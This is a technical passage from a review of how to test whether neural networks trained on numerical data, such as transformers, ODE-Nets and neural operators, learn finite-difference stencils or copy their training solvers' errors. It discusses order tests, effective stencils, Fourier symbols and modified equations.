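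The error can even grow as the step shrinks. In *Deep Learning for Subspace Regression* (2025), a network trained on grids of 100 points had an error of 0.83% on such grids and 6.79% on grids of 500 points. Fitting a line through those two results would give an order of −1.3. The network in *Preconditioned Physics-Informed Neural Operator Training* (2026) became less accurate on grids both coarser and finer than its 65 × 65 training grid. Other networks transfer well, and *Is Zero-Shot Super-Resolution Possible in Operator Learning?* (2026) lists reports of both successes and failures. A network that does badly on an order test may therefore not compute a finite difference, or may compute one only near its training step.

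Training on several step sizes helps distinguish these explanations. Sakarvadia and colleagues found that adding a small amount of high-resolution data to plenty of low-resolution data, which takes less compute, greatly improved accuracy across resolutions. For an order test, the researcher should also hold out some intermediate step sizes from training, because the network might otherwise learn a separate rule for each one.

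Many forecasting transformers receive the samples but not the step size. Sampling sin 2t every 0.1 gives the same numbers as sampling sin t every 0.2, so such a network must treat the two series identically. The researcher can therefore vary the frequency instead of the step size, choosing frequencies that the training data covered.

A network that does not receive the step size h can estimate only the change per sample, h·x', so the researcher has to divide its output by h to get x'. Before this division, the error of a central difference shrinks as h³. A constant error of 0.001 in the output becomes 0.001/h after the division, so the error floor rises as h shrinks.

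Convergence alone is weak evidence that a network implements a numerical algorithm. *Principled Approaches for Extending Neural Architectures to Function Spaces for Operator Learning* (2025) points out that the output of an ordinary convolutional layer converges as the grid becomes finer, but usually to an operation that treats each point separately. If a layer subtracts neighbouring samples without dividing by h, its output converges to zero.

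### Rounded inputs

Some transformers receive each sample as one of a limited number of tokens, which rounds its value. If 100 equal bins cover the range from −1 to 1, each bin is 0.02 wide, and rounding to the centre of the bin adds an error with a standard deviation of about 0.0058. A central difference multiplies this by 0.71/h. In the sine example with h = 0.1, rounding contributes an error of about 0.041 and truncation only 0.0009. When rounding dominates, the error grows as the step shrinks, with slope −1 on a log-log graph. The total error is smallest at a step of 0.28, and second-order behaviour is visible only at steps well above that.

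At very fine steps, the rounding errors of neighbouring samples are no longer independent. With h = 0.01, the two samples in the central difference fall either in the same bin or in adjacent bins, so the estimated slope is either 0 or 1, while the true slope is 0.54. One remedy is to add the same random constant, up to one bin wide, to every sample and average the network's estimates over many constants. The constant does not change the slope, and averaging removes most of the rounding error if the network responds almost linearly.

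### A changed time span

Halving the step size while keeping the number of samples fixed also halves the duration of the signal the network receives. For example, a context of 64 samples covers 6.4 units of time at a step of 0.1 but only 3.2 at a step of 0.05. Keeping the duration fixed instead doubles the number of samples, which may then exceed the longest context used in training.

A similar choice had a large effect in *Physics-Informed Neural Operator Surrogate for 2D Magnetohydrodynamic Reconnection* (2026), which describes a network that simulates magnetised plasma. The network pads the edges of its grid with reflected data. When the padding had a fixed number of grid points, doubling the resolution increased the velocity error tenfold. When the padding grew in proportion to the grid, the error rose only from 4.1% to 4.7% over a fourfold increase in resolution.

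It is best to run the order test both with a fixed number of samples and with a fixed window length. A short stencil shows the same order in both versions because it uses only the last few samples. A low-degree polynomial fit through the whole context shows an order only when the number of samples is fixed, because its truncation error depends on the length of its window. Comparing the two versions therefore separates hypothesis A from a form of hypothesis B that a single order test would not distinguish from it.

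### The convergence test of Krishnapriyan and colleagues

*Learning Continuous Models for Continuous Physics* (Krishnapriyan, Queiruga and colleagues, 2022) is an early application of this idea to learned models, specifically ODE-Nets. In an ODE-Net, a neural network replaces f in the equation x' = f(x), and a standard solver uses the network's output to compute a trajectory. The solver's step during training equals the spacing of the data, Δt, and training adjusts the network's weights until the trajectory matches the samples. After training, one can run the solver with a different step size.

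The researchers ran each trained model over the same time span with steps smaller and larger than Δt, and compared the results with held-out data at the same times. A model passed if its error at every smaller step was at most slightly above its error at Δt. They recommended repeating the test from several starting points.

The first test used a harmonic oscillator sampled every 0.1. A model trained with the Euler method had a very low error at a step of 0.1 and much higher errors at smaller and larger steps, so its error curve had a sharp dip. For a model trained with RK4, a standard fourth-order solver, the error fell as the step shrank, then levelled off. The same contrast appeared for a pendulum in two coordinate systems, a predator–prey model and a fluid flow. With irregularly sampled pendulum data, the Euler model's dip moved to the average spacing.

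A one-parameter case shows why the Euler model failed. Suppose the true equation is x' = −x and the model is x' = wx. Training with Euler steps of 0.1 makes 1 + 0.1w equal to e^(−0.1), the true ratio between successive samples. This gives w = −0.952, the forward difference of the data divided by the present value. Starting from x = 1, the model reaches the correct value of 0.368 after ten steps of 0.1, but it reaches 0.384 after a hundred steps of 0.01. The learned coefficient compensates for the Euler method's error only at the step size used in training. Training with RK4 gives w ≈ −1.000001, close to the true value of −1, because RK4 leaves almost no error to compensate for.

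Training with RK4 helps, but the model can still fail when the data spacing is large. For the harmonic oscillator, a model trained with the second-order midpoint method passed at a spacing of 0.01 and failed at 0.2. The RK4 model passed at 0.2 and failed at 0.5.

Krishnapriyan and colleagues also tested SINDy, a method that estimates derivatives from data and then searches for a short equation that reproduces them. They chose the finite difference themselves, so the experiment shows how a known differencing scheme behaves under the test. The equation passed with the five-point central difference but failed with the forward difference, where it showed the same sharp dip as the Euler model because the two procedures are algebraically identical.

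The slope in a passing model's graph is the order of the solver that the researchers ran, because the error approaches its floor as h^q, where q is that solver's order. The network only evaluates f, so these results do not mean that it has learned to difference or integrate. The floor, however, does give information about the training method. In the decay example, the coefficient is wrong by 0.048 when Δt = 0.1 and by 0.025 when Δt = 0.05, so halving Δt roughly halves the error, as expected for a first-order method. To find the training method's order this way, a researcher has to train several models on different spacings and compare their floors.

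A forecasting transformer has no external solver whose step size a researcher can change, so the test does not carry over directly. Duthé and colleagues suggest that a transformer trained to predict one step ahead might also learn a slightly altered law that matches the sampled data exactly, but they did not test this.

### GPT-2 and the Euler method

In *From Text to Trajectories*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained models with the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to solve differential equations. Each prompt contained worked examples, each giving an equation's numerical coefficients, a final time, a number of time points and the solution at those points. The model then had to give the solution for a new set of coefficients. On logarithmic axes, its error fell as the prompt grew longer, and Ma and colleagues describe its convergence as comparable to or better than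 the Euler method's.

The slopes of the Euler and GPT-2 curves are not comparable, because the horizontal axis means something different for each method. For the Euler method, it is the number of steps between the start and the final time. Doubling the number of steps halves the step size, so the slope shows the order of accuracy. For GPT-2, it is the number of worked examples in the prompt. Another example gives the model more information about how coefficients relate to solutions, but does not divide any time interval more finely. The GPT-2 curve is therefore a learning curve, and its slope would not be an order of accuracy even if it matched the Euler slope.

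The slope also depends on whether the vertical axis shows the error or its square. In a preliminary experiment on the equation y' = ay + b, Ma and colleagues obtained a slope of −0.92 for the mean squared error. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error, so its slope is about −0.46. The Euler method's squared error has a slope of −2. Comparing −0.92 with the Euler method's order of 1 would therefore mix a squared error with an unsquared one.

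Ma and colleagues also call the decline exponential, but a straight line on logarithmic axes represents a power law. With a slope of −0.92, each doubling of the number of examples divides the squared error by about 1.9. Under exponential decay, each doubling would divide the error by the square of the previous factor, and the graph would curve downwards.

Their summary table is also wrong to list the explicit Euler method as first order but the implicit Euler method, which evaluates f at the end of each step instead of the start, as second order. Both methods have a local error, made in a single step, proportional to h². Covering a fixed stretch of time takes a number of steps proportional to 1/h, so the global error is proportional to h for both. The table gives the global order for the explicit method and the local order for the implicit one. For y' = −y from y(0) = 1, halving h from 0.1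 to 0.05 reduces the implicit method's error after one step from 0.0043 to 0.0012, a factor of 3.7, and its error at t = 1 from 0.0177 to 0.0090, a factor of 1.96.

The same prompts could be used for an experiment closer to an order test. The number of time points is already an input, so a researcher could hold the number of examples fixed and request the same solution at 10, 20 and 40 points. If the model took one Euler step between neighbouring points, its error at the final time would halve each time the number of points doubled. If it had learned a direct map from coefficients to solutions, the error would stay roughly the same. The training solutions came from an accurate solver regardless of the number of points, so training did not reward Euler-like errors.

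### Counting transitions instead of estimating derivatives

Varying context length is a poor substitute for varying step size, but it can still provide evidence about an algorithm. A longer context should not reduce the error of a fixed stencil, which needs only a few samples, but it should keep reducing the error of a method that gathers statistics.

Bao, Lai and Gilpin (2026) used this difference in *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context*. They trained small transformers on a series from one chaotic system and tested them on series from another, without further training. They distinguish two ways a model could represent the new system's motion. It could approximate time derivatives, as SINDy and many solvers do, or a transfer operator, which describes how probabilities move between states over one time step.

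In practice, a transfer operator is a table of transition probabilities. The simplest way to estimate one, Ulam's method, is to divide the possible states into cells and count the moves between them. If the series visits cell 7 forty times and moves from there to cell 8 thirty times, the table's entry is 0.75. This method never subtracts one sample from another. Bao and colleagues use short runs of consecutive tokens as states, because a single measured variable rarely determines what a chaotic system will do next.

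The expected error of such a table follows from ordinary sampling statistics. Suppose that state i can lead to M different states and occurs N times in the context. The estimate of a transition probability p then has variance p(1 − p)/N. Bao and colleagues measure the error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and, for small errors, is half the sum of the squared errors divided by the true probabilities. Its expected value is

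½ Σ (1 − p)/N = (M − 1)/(2N).

N grows in proportion to the context length C, so the divergence falls as 1/C. The table also implies a long-run distribution, the share of time the system spends in each state, and the error in that distribution falls at the same rate. Bao and colleagues measured this error for 500 transformers, each with its own pair of training and test systems, and found that it fell at about this rate.

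They also extracted a transition table from a transformer's predictions and compared it with one estimated from all the variables of the true system, most of which the transformer never received. The eigenvalues of each table show how quickly different patterns of probability fade. An eigenvalue of 1 belongs to the long-run distribution, and one just below 1 belongs to a pattern that persists for many steps, such as a tendency to stay in one region. The leading eigenvalues of the two tables closely matched.

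### How far these results exclude differencing

The improvement with context is good evidence that the transformer does not forecast only by applying a fixed formula to its last few samples. It could still use differencing as part of a longer procedure. For example, it could take differences throughout the context, fit an equation to them and use the equation to forecast, much as SINDy does. That equation would also become more accurate as the context grew.

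Methods other than counting can also produce the 1/C rate. Ahmed and Yang (2026), in *In-Context Estimation and Prediction for Parametric ODEs*, construct a transformer that estimates the unknown parameters of a differential equation from n noisy observations. It compares candidate parameters with the data, then improves the best one by gradient descent. They prove that its error is at most of order √(log n / n) if the network approximates the equation's solutions well enough. The squared error then falls roughly as 1/n, as would a divergence that depends on squared errors. A transformer that identifies the governing equation, as in hypothesis C, could therefore produce almost the same graph as one that counts transitions.

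Copying can also produce this rate. Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context parroting*, study a method that finds the past stretch most similar to the latest samples and repeats whatever followed it. Longer contexts contain closer matches, and how quickly the matches improve depends on the fractal dimension of the attractor, the set of states that a chaotic system visits in the long run. On an attractor of dimension d, the distance to the nearest of C past states shrinks roughly as C^(−1/d), so the squared distance falls as 1/C when d is about 2. The Lorenz attractor has a dimension of about 2.06. Bao and colleagues argue that their transformers do more than copy. Measuring the rate separately for low- and high-dimensional systems would test this, because counting gives a rate of 1/C in any dimension.

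The matching eigenvalues are weaker evidence against differencing than they appear. Bao and colleagues built the transformer's table from its predictions, and any accurate forecaster's predictions would give a similar table, whether it counted, differenced or solved an equation. The match shows that the transformer captures the slow behaviour of a system absent from its training, which is impressive, but it does not show how the transformer computes its predictions.

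The design also discouraged differencing. The transformers received each sample as one of 100 tokens, and a network has to learn the numerical order of its tokens before it can subtract their values. Even then, as the sine example showed, rounding to 100 bins can obscure the slope. The training objective, cross-entropy, rewards correct probabilities for the next token. Zhang and Gilpin link copying in Chronos, a large forecasting model, to the combination of binned inputs and cross-entropy, because this combination encourages a model to preserve the frequencies of short token sequences. In models trained to minimise squared error, they instead saw forecasts drift towards the average.

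The transformers were also small, with two layers and one attention head per layer. Earlier work that Bao and colleagues cite shows that two such layers can count which token follows which. Taking differences, fitting an equation and integrating it would probably require more layers, so not finding that procedure here would be little evidence about larger models. The results make counting the better-supported account of small transformers with binned inputs, but don't settle whether deep networks with continuous inputs use differencing.

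Varying both the step size h and the context length would give a sharper test. At a fixed context length, a counting network's error depends on how often each state occurs and how wide the bins are. A network that differences its input would have an additional error that grows as h^p.

### Delay embedding and the slope

Bao and colleagues found that their transformers relied on more past tokens when the test system had more dimensions. This agrees with Takens' theorem, under which enough past values of one variable usually determine a system's complete state. For an attractor of dimension d, 2d + 1 values suffice. Using past values in this way is called delay embedding.

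In a study of delay embedding in one-layer transformers, Duthé and colleagues tested a system of two masses connected by springs, which vibrates at two frequencies. A transformer that received the positions of both masses at three successive times recovered both frequencies. When it received only the first mass's position, it failed with three successive values and succeeded with four. Predicting each vibration takes two past values, so four values determine the next one exactly. For noiseless data of this kind, the error falls sharply at a certain context length instead of declining gradually as a power of it, so the slope of a line fitted to these errors on logarithmic axes would be meaningless.

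Their experiment with the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear system, is more relevant to differencing. The oscillator's state consists of a position and a velocity. When a transformer received both, it did no better than a simple feed-forward network that used only the present state. When both networks received only positions, sampled every 0.1, the transformer did much better because it could use the last five samples. For a given oscillator position, its attention output varied with the phase of the oscillation.

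That output must carry information equivalent to the velocity, but the network need not have computed a velocity to produce it. Duthé and colleagues found that in models without information about sample order, attention weighted the five samples nearly equally and so produced a plain average. On a rising line, the present value exceeds this average by 2h times the slope, so subtracting the average from the present value and dividing by 2h gives a valid finite difference. It is first-order, with a leading error of −(3h/2)x'', three times that of the backward difference.

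The later layers receive the average from the attention layer and the current value from the path around it. They could subtract one from the other to get the slope, or they could map both directly to the next position without computing the slope. A linear probe would recover the slope in either case.

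## Input-response tests: recovering a numerical scheme from a trained model

Many combinations of samples have the same order of accuracy, so an order test cannot identify which one a network uses. A researcher can measure the combination by changing the input slightly and recording how the output changes, which requires no access to the network's internals. If the training data came from a known numerical scheme, the researcher can also compare the measured sample weights with the scheme's.

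### Measuring the effective stencil

The weight a network gives to one input sample is the change in its output after a small nudge δ to that sample, divided by δ. Repeating this for every sample gives the network's effective stencil, the set of weights that describes its response to small input changes. If the inputs are continuous, automatic differentiation can compute all the weights at once. If the inputs are binned, the nudges have to be several bins wide, because a nudge smaller than one bin either changes nothing or moves the sample by a whole bin.

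The weights on x(t) and x(t − h) depend on which quantity the network outputs. They are 1/h and −1/h for the backward difference, and 2 and −1 for the forecast 2x(t) − x(t − h).

The researcher can also add a small wave to the whole input instead of nudging one sample. Dividing the output's component at the wave's frequency by the input's gives the Fourier symbol at that frequency. The two measurements contain the same information for a method that treats all positions alike, because its symbol is the sum of its weights, each multiplied by e^(iωjh) for a sample j positions away. Waves avoid the spike that a single-sample nudge puts into a smooth series.

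An effective stencil identifies a fixed formula only if the response is proportional to the nudge and the weights are the same for different signals. Suppose a network forecasts exponential decay by multiplying the present value by the ratio of the last two samples, so that its output is x(t)²/x(t − h). On a series with kh = 0.1, its effective stencil has weights 1.81 and −0.82, which a researcher could mistake for 2 and −1 if the measurements were imprecise. On a series with kh = 0.5, the weights are 1.21 and −0.37. A fixed formula would have the same weights in both cases, so the change shows that the network infers the decay rate from the data.

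The size of the perturbation can affect the result of the test. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) compares AI weather models with conventional numerical ones by perturbing their starting conditions. The smallest perturbations grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two in the numerical models, as the butterfly effect requires, but in none of the AI models. Large perturbations grew similarly in both kinds of model, so a test that used only large ones would have missed the difference.

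### Attention weights are not the stencil

A transformer's attention weights assign a number to each input position, as a stencil does, but they cannot be negative, so a stencil's signs have to come from the learned matrices that transform the hidden states. Suppose one attention head attends only to the present sample and multiplies it by 1/h, and another attends only to the previous sample and multiplies it by −1/h. Both attention weights are 1, but the effective stencil is 1/h and −1/h. Training can produce this kind of division. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) reports that heads separate into positive and negative groups in single-layer transformers that learn to solve linear regression problems from examples in the prompt.

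Attention weights also depend on the input. A head outputs Σ aⱼvⱼ, where aⱼ is the attention weight on position j and vⱼ is the transformed hidden state there. A small change to the sample at position i in the first layer changes this output by

aᵢ·Δvᵢ + Σ vⱼ·Δaⱼ.

A plot of attention weights shows only the aᵢ in this expression. It leaves out the transformation from samples to vᵢ, the changes in attention, the path around attention, and all later layers.

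Attention weights may not be unique. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) proves that when a sequence is longer than the dimension of the attention head, infinitely many attention patterns can give the same output. It also finds that information from different input tokens mixes heavily across layers, so attention to a position in a late layer can't be read as attention to the input sample that started there. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) changed the attention weights of trained text classifiers and measured how the predictions changed. Large weights predicted large effects only roughly, and rankings based on gradients often predicted them better.

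### Waves through an in-context operator network

In *Spectral Audit of In-Context Operator Networks*, Gao, Yang and Karniadakis (2026) applied a wave test to a transformer with six layers and eight heads per layer. The network solves partial differential equations, which describe quantities that vary in space and time. Its prompt contains five pairs of profiles. Each pair shows a quantity along a line at the start and at a later time, and all five pairs obey the same equation with the same hidden parameter, such as a speed. The network then has to predict the later profile for a new starting profile, called the query.

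Gao and colleagues held the five examples fixed and differentiated the prediction with respect to the query. Each profile has 100 samples, so the derivatives form a 100-by-100 matrix, the Jacobian. Each row is the effective stencil of one output position. They then calculated how the Jacobian transforms waves of each frequency and compared the result with the true equation's response.

The simplest equation in the study was advection, u_t + c·u_x = 0, where the subscripts denote derivatives with respect to time and position. Its solutions move at speed c without changing shape. The correct response therefore keeps every wave's amplitude, shifts its phase by an amount proportional to its frequency, and creates no other frequencies. The transformer nearly met all three conditions within the frequency range of its training data, but at higher frequencies its response fell rapidly towards zero.

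The test has to include phase because a network can preserve every amplitude and still move the profile by the wrong distance. The same error in distance causes a larger phase error at higher frequencies. If the predicted shift is wrong by 1% of the length of the line, a wave with 4 periods on the line is out of phase by 14 degrees and one with 16 periods by 58 degrees. In an ablation, Gao and colleagues trained one network on profiles with up to 8 periods and another on profiles with up to 16. Both predicted the smoother profiles about equally well. Above 8 periods, the network with the narrower training range got both the phase and the amplitude wrong, so it had not learned a shift that applied to every wave.

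Two nonlinear equations needed a different version of the check across signals, because their correct response depends on the profile. Burgers' equation, u_t + u·u_x = c·u_xx, is a simple model of a fluid in which fast parts catch up with slow ones and viscosity c smooths the resulting steep fronts. The Allen–Cahn equation, u_t = ε²·u_xx + u − u³, describes separation into two phases. Near u = 0, it amplifies a small wave with k periods on the line if 4π²ε²k² is less than 1, and damps it otherwise. With ε = 0.05, waves with up to three periods grow and waves with more periods shrink. For both equations, the transformer's response changed as expected with the hidden parameter and the query, though its errors were larger for Burgers profiles with steep fronts.

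As a negative control, Gao and colleagues trained a network on Burgers prompts in which the five examples had one viscosity and the query another. When tested on consistent prompts, this network responded to waves less accurately than the properly trained one. A network can therefore fail the test, so passing it is informative. But the control network's ordinary predictions were also worse, so the control does not show that the wave test detects faults that prediction error misses. The bandwidth ablation is better evidence of that because it shows at which frequencies the network fails, and how.

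These experiments show that the measurement works on a transformer, but they do not test whether the transformer uses finite differences. In one of the advection tests, the correct answer was a shift of 40 grid positions, so the correct effective stencil is a single weight of 1 on a sample 40 positions away, which amounts to copying. For Burgers' equation, the reference responses came from a numerical solver, and Gao and colleagues did not compare them with those of any other solver. Agreement with these responses therefore does not show whether the network learned only the equation or also the solver's errors.

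### The modified equation

Numerical analysts can describe a solver's errors with a modified equation, a slightly altered differential equation that the scheme solves more accurately than the intended one. For example, the Euler method with a step of 0.1 solves x' = −x by multiplying x by 0.9 at every step. Since 0.9 = e^(−0.1054), the samples lie exactly on a solution of the modified equation x' = −1.054x. A network that fits these samples perfectly has learned a decay rate of 1.054 instead of 1, and testing it on more samples from the same solver will not reveal the error.

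For equations in space and time, the modified equation shows what kind of error to expect. The upwind scheme for the advection equation replaces u_x with a one-sided difference, taken on the side the profile comes from. The leading error of this difference, −(h/2)u_xx, adds a term to the equation that damps waves as viscosity does. The leading error of a central difference, (h²/6)u_xxx, leaves amplitudes unchanged but makes short waves travel at the wrong speed.

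The situation is reversed when the data are exact but the training procedure contains a solver, as in the ODE-Nets that Krishnapriyan and colleagues tested. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *On Numerical Integration in Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, worked out what such a network learns. They look for the equation whose numerical solution equals the exact solution of the true one, and call it the inverse modified differential equation. For the Euler method, its first terms are

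f_h = f + (h/2)·f'f + (h²/6)·(f''f² + f'f'f) + …,

written here for a single variable. For f(x) = −x and h = 0.1, they give −x·(1 − 0.05 + 0.0017), or −0.952x. This is the coefficient that the Euler model learned in the earlier decay example. The midpoint method has no term proportional to h, and its coefficient is about −1.002.

Using the Euler method only to generate the data or only in training produces errors of opposite sign. With Euler-generated data and an exact training procedure, the network learns a coefficient of −1.054 instead of −1. With exact data and a training procedure that uses the Euler method, it learns −0.952. If both use the Euler method with the same step, the errors cancel and the network learns −1.

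Zhu and colleagues prove that the learned function differs from the true f by at most a constant times h^p plus a multiple of the remaining training error, where h is the step size and p is the order of the solver used in training. They tested this on a pendulum by training separate networks with different step sizes. The error in the learned function shrank with order 1.01 for the Euler method and 1.97 for the midpoint method.

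The theorem of Zhu and colleagues assumes that the true and learned functions do not vary too sharply, and two of their examples show why this is needed. In the first, two Euler steps multiply x by (1 + λh)², which is 0.81 for h = 0.1 whether λ is −1 or −19. A network trained through two such steps could learn either value and fit the data equally well. In the second, the true equation contains an oscillation that completes exactly one cycle between samples, so the data cannot reveal it. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that ordinary training avoids the sharply varying solutions because networks tend to fit smooth functions first.

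### Two solvers and identical networks

*The Symbol of the Surrogate* (Patel, 2026) examines whether a network trained on a solver's output has learned the true evolution or the solver's version of it. The main experiment uses the advection equation on a periodic line sampled at 64 points. The true profile moves half a grid spacing per time step. One set of networks learned from the upwind scheme and another from the Crank–Nicolson scheme, which uses central differences averaged over the start and end of the step. A control group learned from exact solutions.

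At this step size, the two schemes make completely different errors. The table below gives the weights from Patel's formulas for one time step. The last two columns are for a wave with four samples per period.

| One time step | 2 upstream | 1 upstream | Same position | 1 downstream | 2 downstream | Amplitude kept | Distance moved, relative to the true distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
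| Exact | −0.21 | 0.64 | 0.64 | −0.21 | 0.13 | 100% | 100% |
| Upwind | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 71% | 100% |
| Crank–Nicolson | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.94 | −0.24 | 0.03 | 100% | 62% |

The upwind scheme averages two neighbouring samples, which puts the wave in the right place but flattens it. Crank–Nicolson preserves the wave's height but delays it.

Patel sent a wave of amplitude 0.01 through the trained network once for each frequency and calculated the Fourier symbol from the output. Amplitudes from 0.0001 to 0.1 gave the same symbol to within 1%, so the response was proportional to the input. When Patel applied the same procedure to the solvers themselves, it recovered their known symbols to within rounding error.

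The provenance coefficient α then expresses where the network's symbol lies between the exact symbol and the solver's. It is 0 at the exact symbol and 1 at the solver's. Formally,

α = Re[(G − G_exact)·(G_scheme − G_exact)*] / |G_scheme − G_exact|²,

where G is the network's symbol and the asterisk denotes the complex conjugate. Suppose a network correctly moves the wave in the table but keeps only 80% of its amplitude. The upwind scheme loses 29% and this network loses 20%, so α is 0.20/0.29, or about 0.68. The coefficient measures only one direction of error. A network with α = 1 could have an additional error at right angles to the solver's, which has to be measured separately. In Patel's advection experiments, that additional error was negligible.

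A single solver would leave the result ambiguous, because neural networks tend to smooth away high frequencies whatever their training data. A network that had learned nothing from the upwind scheme but lost 20% of the wave to this smoothing would also have α = 0.68. Crank–Nicolson helps because it delays waves, which smoothing does not do. The same 20% loss would give α = 0.10 when measured against Crank–Nicolson.

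Subtracting one network's symbol from the other's makes the comparison stronger. The networks have the same architecture, starting weights, inputs and training schedule, so any smoothing they share cancels. The difference would be zero if smoothing were the only cause of error. If each network copied its solver perfectly, the amplitude part of the difference would average −0.2406 and the phase part −0.6845 over the upper half of the frequencies.

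### Patel's results

Patel first trained two groups of convolutional networks, one on the upwind scheme and the other on Crank–Nicolson. The difference between the groups was −0.2406 in amplitude and −0.6841 in phase, or 100.0% and 99.9% of the values for perfect copying. The provenance coefficient was 1.000 for both solvers. Over the upper half of the frequencies, the upwind-trained networks kept an average of 0.395 of the amplitude, exactly as the upwind scheme does, and the Crank–Nicolson-trained networks had the same average delay as the Crank–Nicolson scheme, 0.824 radians.

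A convolutional network might copy these schemes because it cannot represent anything else. Crank–Nicolson's weights fall about eightfold with each further position, so a network that can use ten positions on either side can represent the scheme almost perfectly. The weights of the exact shift fall only in inverse proportion to distance, so the same network cannot represent that shift accurately. The convolutional networks trained on exact data had a mean squared error of 0.0033, more than 10,000 times that of the networks trained on solver data.

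Patel therefore repeated the experiment with a Fourier neural operator, a network that decomposes its input into waves and multiplies each wave by a learned factor. Trained on exact data, it kept 0.999 of the amplitude, with a delay of 0.001 radians. Trained on solver data, the same architecture copied the solver, with differences of −0.2402 and −0.6837. This is the most persuasive control in the study because it shows that the network could have learned the exact evolution and that the measurement does not return "solver" for every network.

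The Fourier neural operators initially failed to train because one computing platform calculated some gradients incorrectly. Patel notes that the failed networks would have led to the plausible but wrong conclusion that non-local networks do not copy their solvers. A researcher should therefore check that a network has learned its task before interpreting its measured stencil.

For Burgers' equation, Patel compared solvers that differed only in how they discretised the u·u_x term. Because the equation is nonlinear, Patel compared the output's high-frequency energy instead of a single symbol. The output of the network trained on the upwind solver was 5.4 times closer to that solver's output than to that of a more accurate reference solver. For the network trained on central differences, the ratio was 26.8.

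Those tests used states from each network's own solver. When Patel gave all the networks and solvers the same mixture of states, the ratios were 3.5 and 24.4. On states from the reference solver, they rose to 50.2 and 52.4. These larger ratios are not better evidence of copying, because a version of the provenance coefficient was about 2.8 on the same states, meaning the networks departed from the reference nearly three times as far as their solvers did. Patel attributes this to extrapolation beyond the training data. The preference for the training solver appears in every test, but the match is close only on inputs like the training data.

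The evidence also disappeared when the Burgers networks ran for many steps, with each output becoming the next input. All of them smoothed the solution too much, which hid the differences between solvers. A researcher looking for a numerical scheme should therefore measure single steps.

Finally, Patel trained the convolutional networks further on exact solutions. With only 25 samples, compared with 4,000 in the original training, α fell from 1.000 to 0.008 for the upwind networks and to −0.021 for the Crank–Nicolson networks. With larger sets of exact samples, the mean squared error levelled off at 0.0035, about the same as for convolutional networks trained only on exact data. The networks had lost the solver's characteristic error but still could not represent the exact shift, so an α of 0 does not mean that a network is accurate.

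### Networks that improve on their solver

A negative α would mean that a network had overshot the exact answer in the direction away from its solver. More generally, a network can be more accurate than the solver that generated its training data. *Neural Emulator Superiority* (Koehler and Thuerey, 2025) shows this for a two-weight stencil trained on an implicit upwind solver. The stencil was trained on waves of a single frequency and made smaller errors than the solver on some higher frequencies.

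This is consistent with Patel's result, because Patel's training data contained all frequencies in roughly equal amounts. Training data with a single frequency determine the network's response only at that frequency, and the form of the network determines the response at all others. A measured stencil is therefore evidence of what the network learned from its solver only at frequencies well represented in training.

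Koehler and Thuerey also tested transformers. None of their architectures was more accurate than the training solver on the first step, but nearly all became more accurate than it over repeated steps. When they trained on a single frequency and tested on several, only the convolutional network reproduced the advantage of the two-weight stencil. The transformer generalised poorly, so Patel's results may not extend to transformers.

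### Reading an artificial viscosity from a model

Flouris (2026), in *Structure-preserving fidelity diagnostics for partial differential equations*, used simpler models and recovered a term of the modified equation directly. Each model is a stencil extended with quadratic terms, so it predicts a sample's rate of change from a weighted sum of neighbouring samples and their products. A formula gives the best-fitting coefficients without iterative training. This removes the random variation of training from the comparison but makes the task much easier than recovering a scheme from a deep network.

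For Burgers' equation, one solver used central differences with an artificial viscosity of h/2, a common way to keep simulations stable. With 192 samples on a line of length 2π, h/2 is 0.01636, which adds 41% to the true viscosity of 0.04. Flouris added small waves to a flat profile and calculated how quickly the learned model damped them. A wave with wavenumber k decays at a rate equal to the viscosity times k², so dividing the decay rate by k² gives the viscosity. The model's viscosity exceeded 0.04 by 0.01631, which is 99.7% of h/2.

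The wave speeds also matched the solver's. A central difference makes waves with 12 samples per period travel 4.5% too slowly. The learned speeds were within 0.04% of the solver's.

Ordinary test error did not reveal any of this. One model was trained on data from an accurate solver, one on data from central differences, and one on data from central differences with artificial viscosity. Their test errors were within a factor of 1.7 of one another, but when Flouris compared their longer predictions with the true solution, the errors differed by a factor of 71.

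The measurement was reliable only because the model could represent the solver. Upwind differencing of Burgers' equation switches sides with the sign of u, and a fixed polynomial can reproduce this switch only on average. For that solver, the measured artificial viscosity ranged from 0.77 to 1.45 times the predicted average, depending on the random training data.

### Separating schemes of the same order

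Schemes of the same order often violate different physical laws. The Korteweg–de Vries equation, a model of shallow-water waves, contains the derivative of u², which can be written as (u²)_x or 2u·u_x. These forms are equal in calculus but differ on a grid. For neighbouring samples 1, 2 and 4 with spacing 1, a central difference of u² gives (16 − 1)/2 = 7.5, while 2u times the central difference of u gives 2 · 2 · 1.5 = 6.

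Both forms are second-order accurate, and so is a mixture of two-thirds of the first and one-third of the second. Only the mixture conserves momentum, the total of u² along the line. Flouris trained a model on data from each scheme and measured how far each model's rate of change violated conservation of momentum. The worst model's violation was 123 times as large as that of the model trained on the mixture. The exact size of the small violations means little, however, because imperfect fitting sets a lower limit here too. The model trained on an accurate reference solver violated conservation more than the model trained on the mixture, although the reference solver and the mixture both conserve momentum to within rounding.

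Each structure test detects only some schemes. A test of whether the model gives consistent results for a moving observer could not distinguish central differences from central differences with artificial viscosity, because viscosity does not depend on the observer's motion. A test of energy loss separated these schemes easily, but it required knowing the true viscosity. Total mass could not distinguish the schemes because every scheme conserved it.

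Noise can hide the differences completely. Flouris estimated the rates of change in the training data with a fourth-order finite difference in time, which amplifies noise. For the Korteweg–de Vries equation, the structure tests worked with noise of one part in 100,000. At one part in 1,000, all of them gave values around 10⁻⁶, above every momentum violation measured for the learned models at the lower noise level.

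On four of the five systems in the study, models that violated the conservation laws more also tended to predict worse, with rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.94. The exception was two-dimensional fluid flow, described by the Navier–Stokes equations. The models for this system were trained on four second-order schemes that differ in whether they conserve energy, enstrophy (a measure of the total rotation in the flow), both, or neither. Tests of the two quantities together identified the model trained on the scheme that conserves both, although the largest difference between models was only a factor of 5.6. That model had only the third-lowest prediction error of the four, so the tests identified the scheme but not the most accurate model.

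### Why self-consistency cannot reveal a solver

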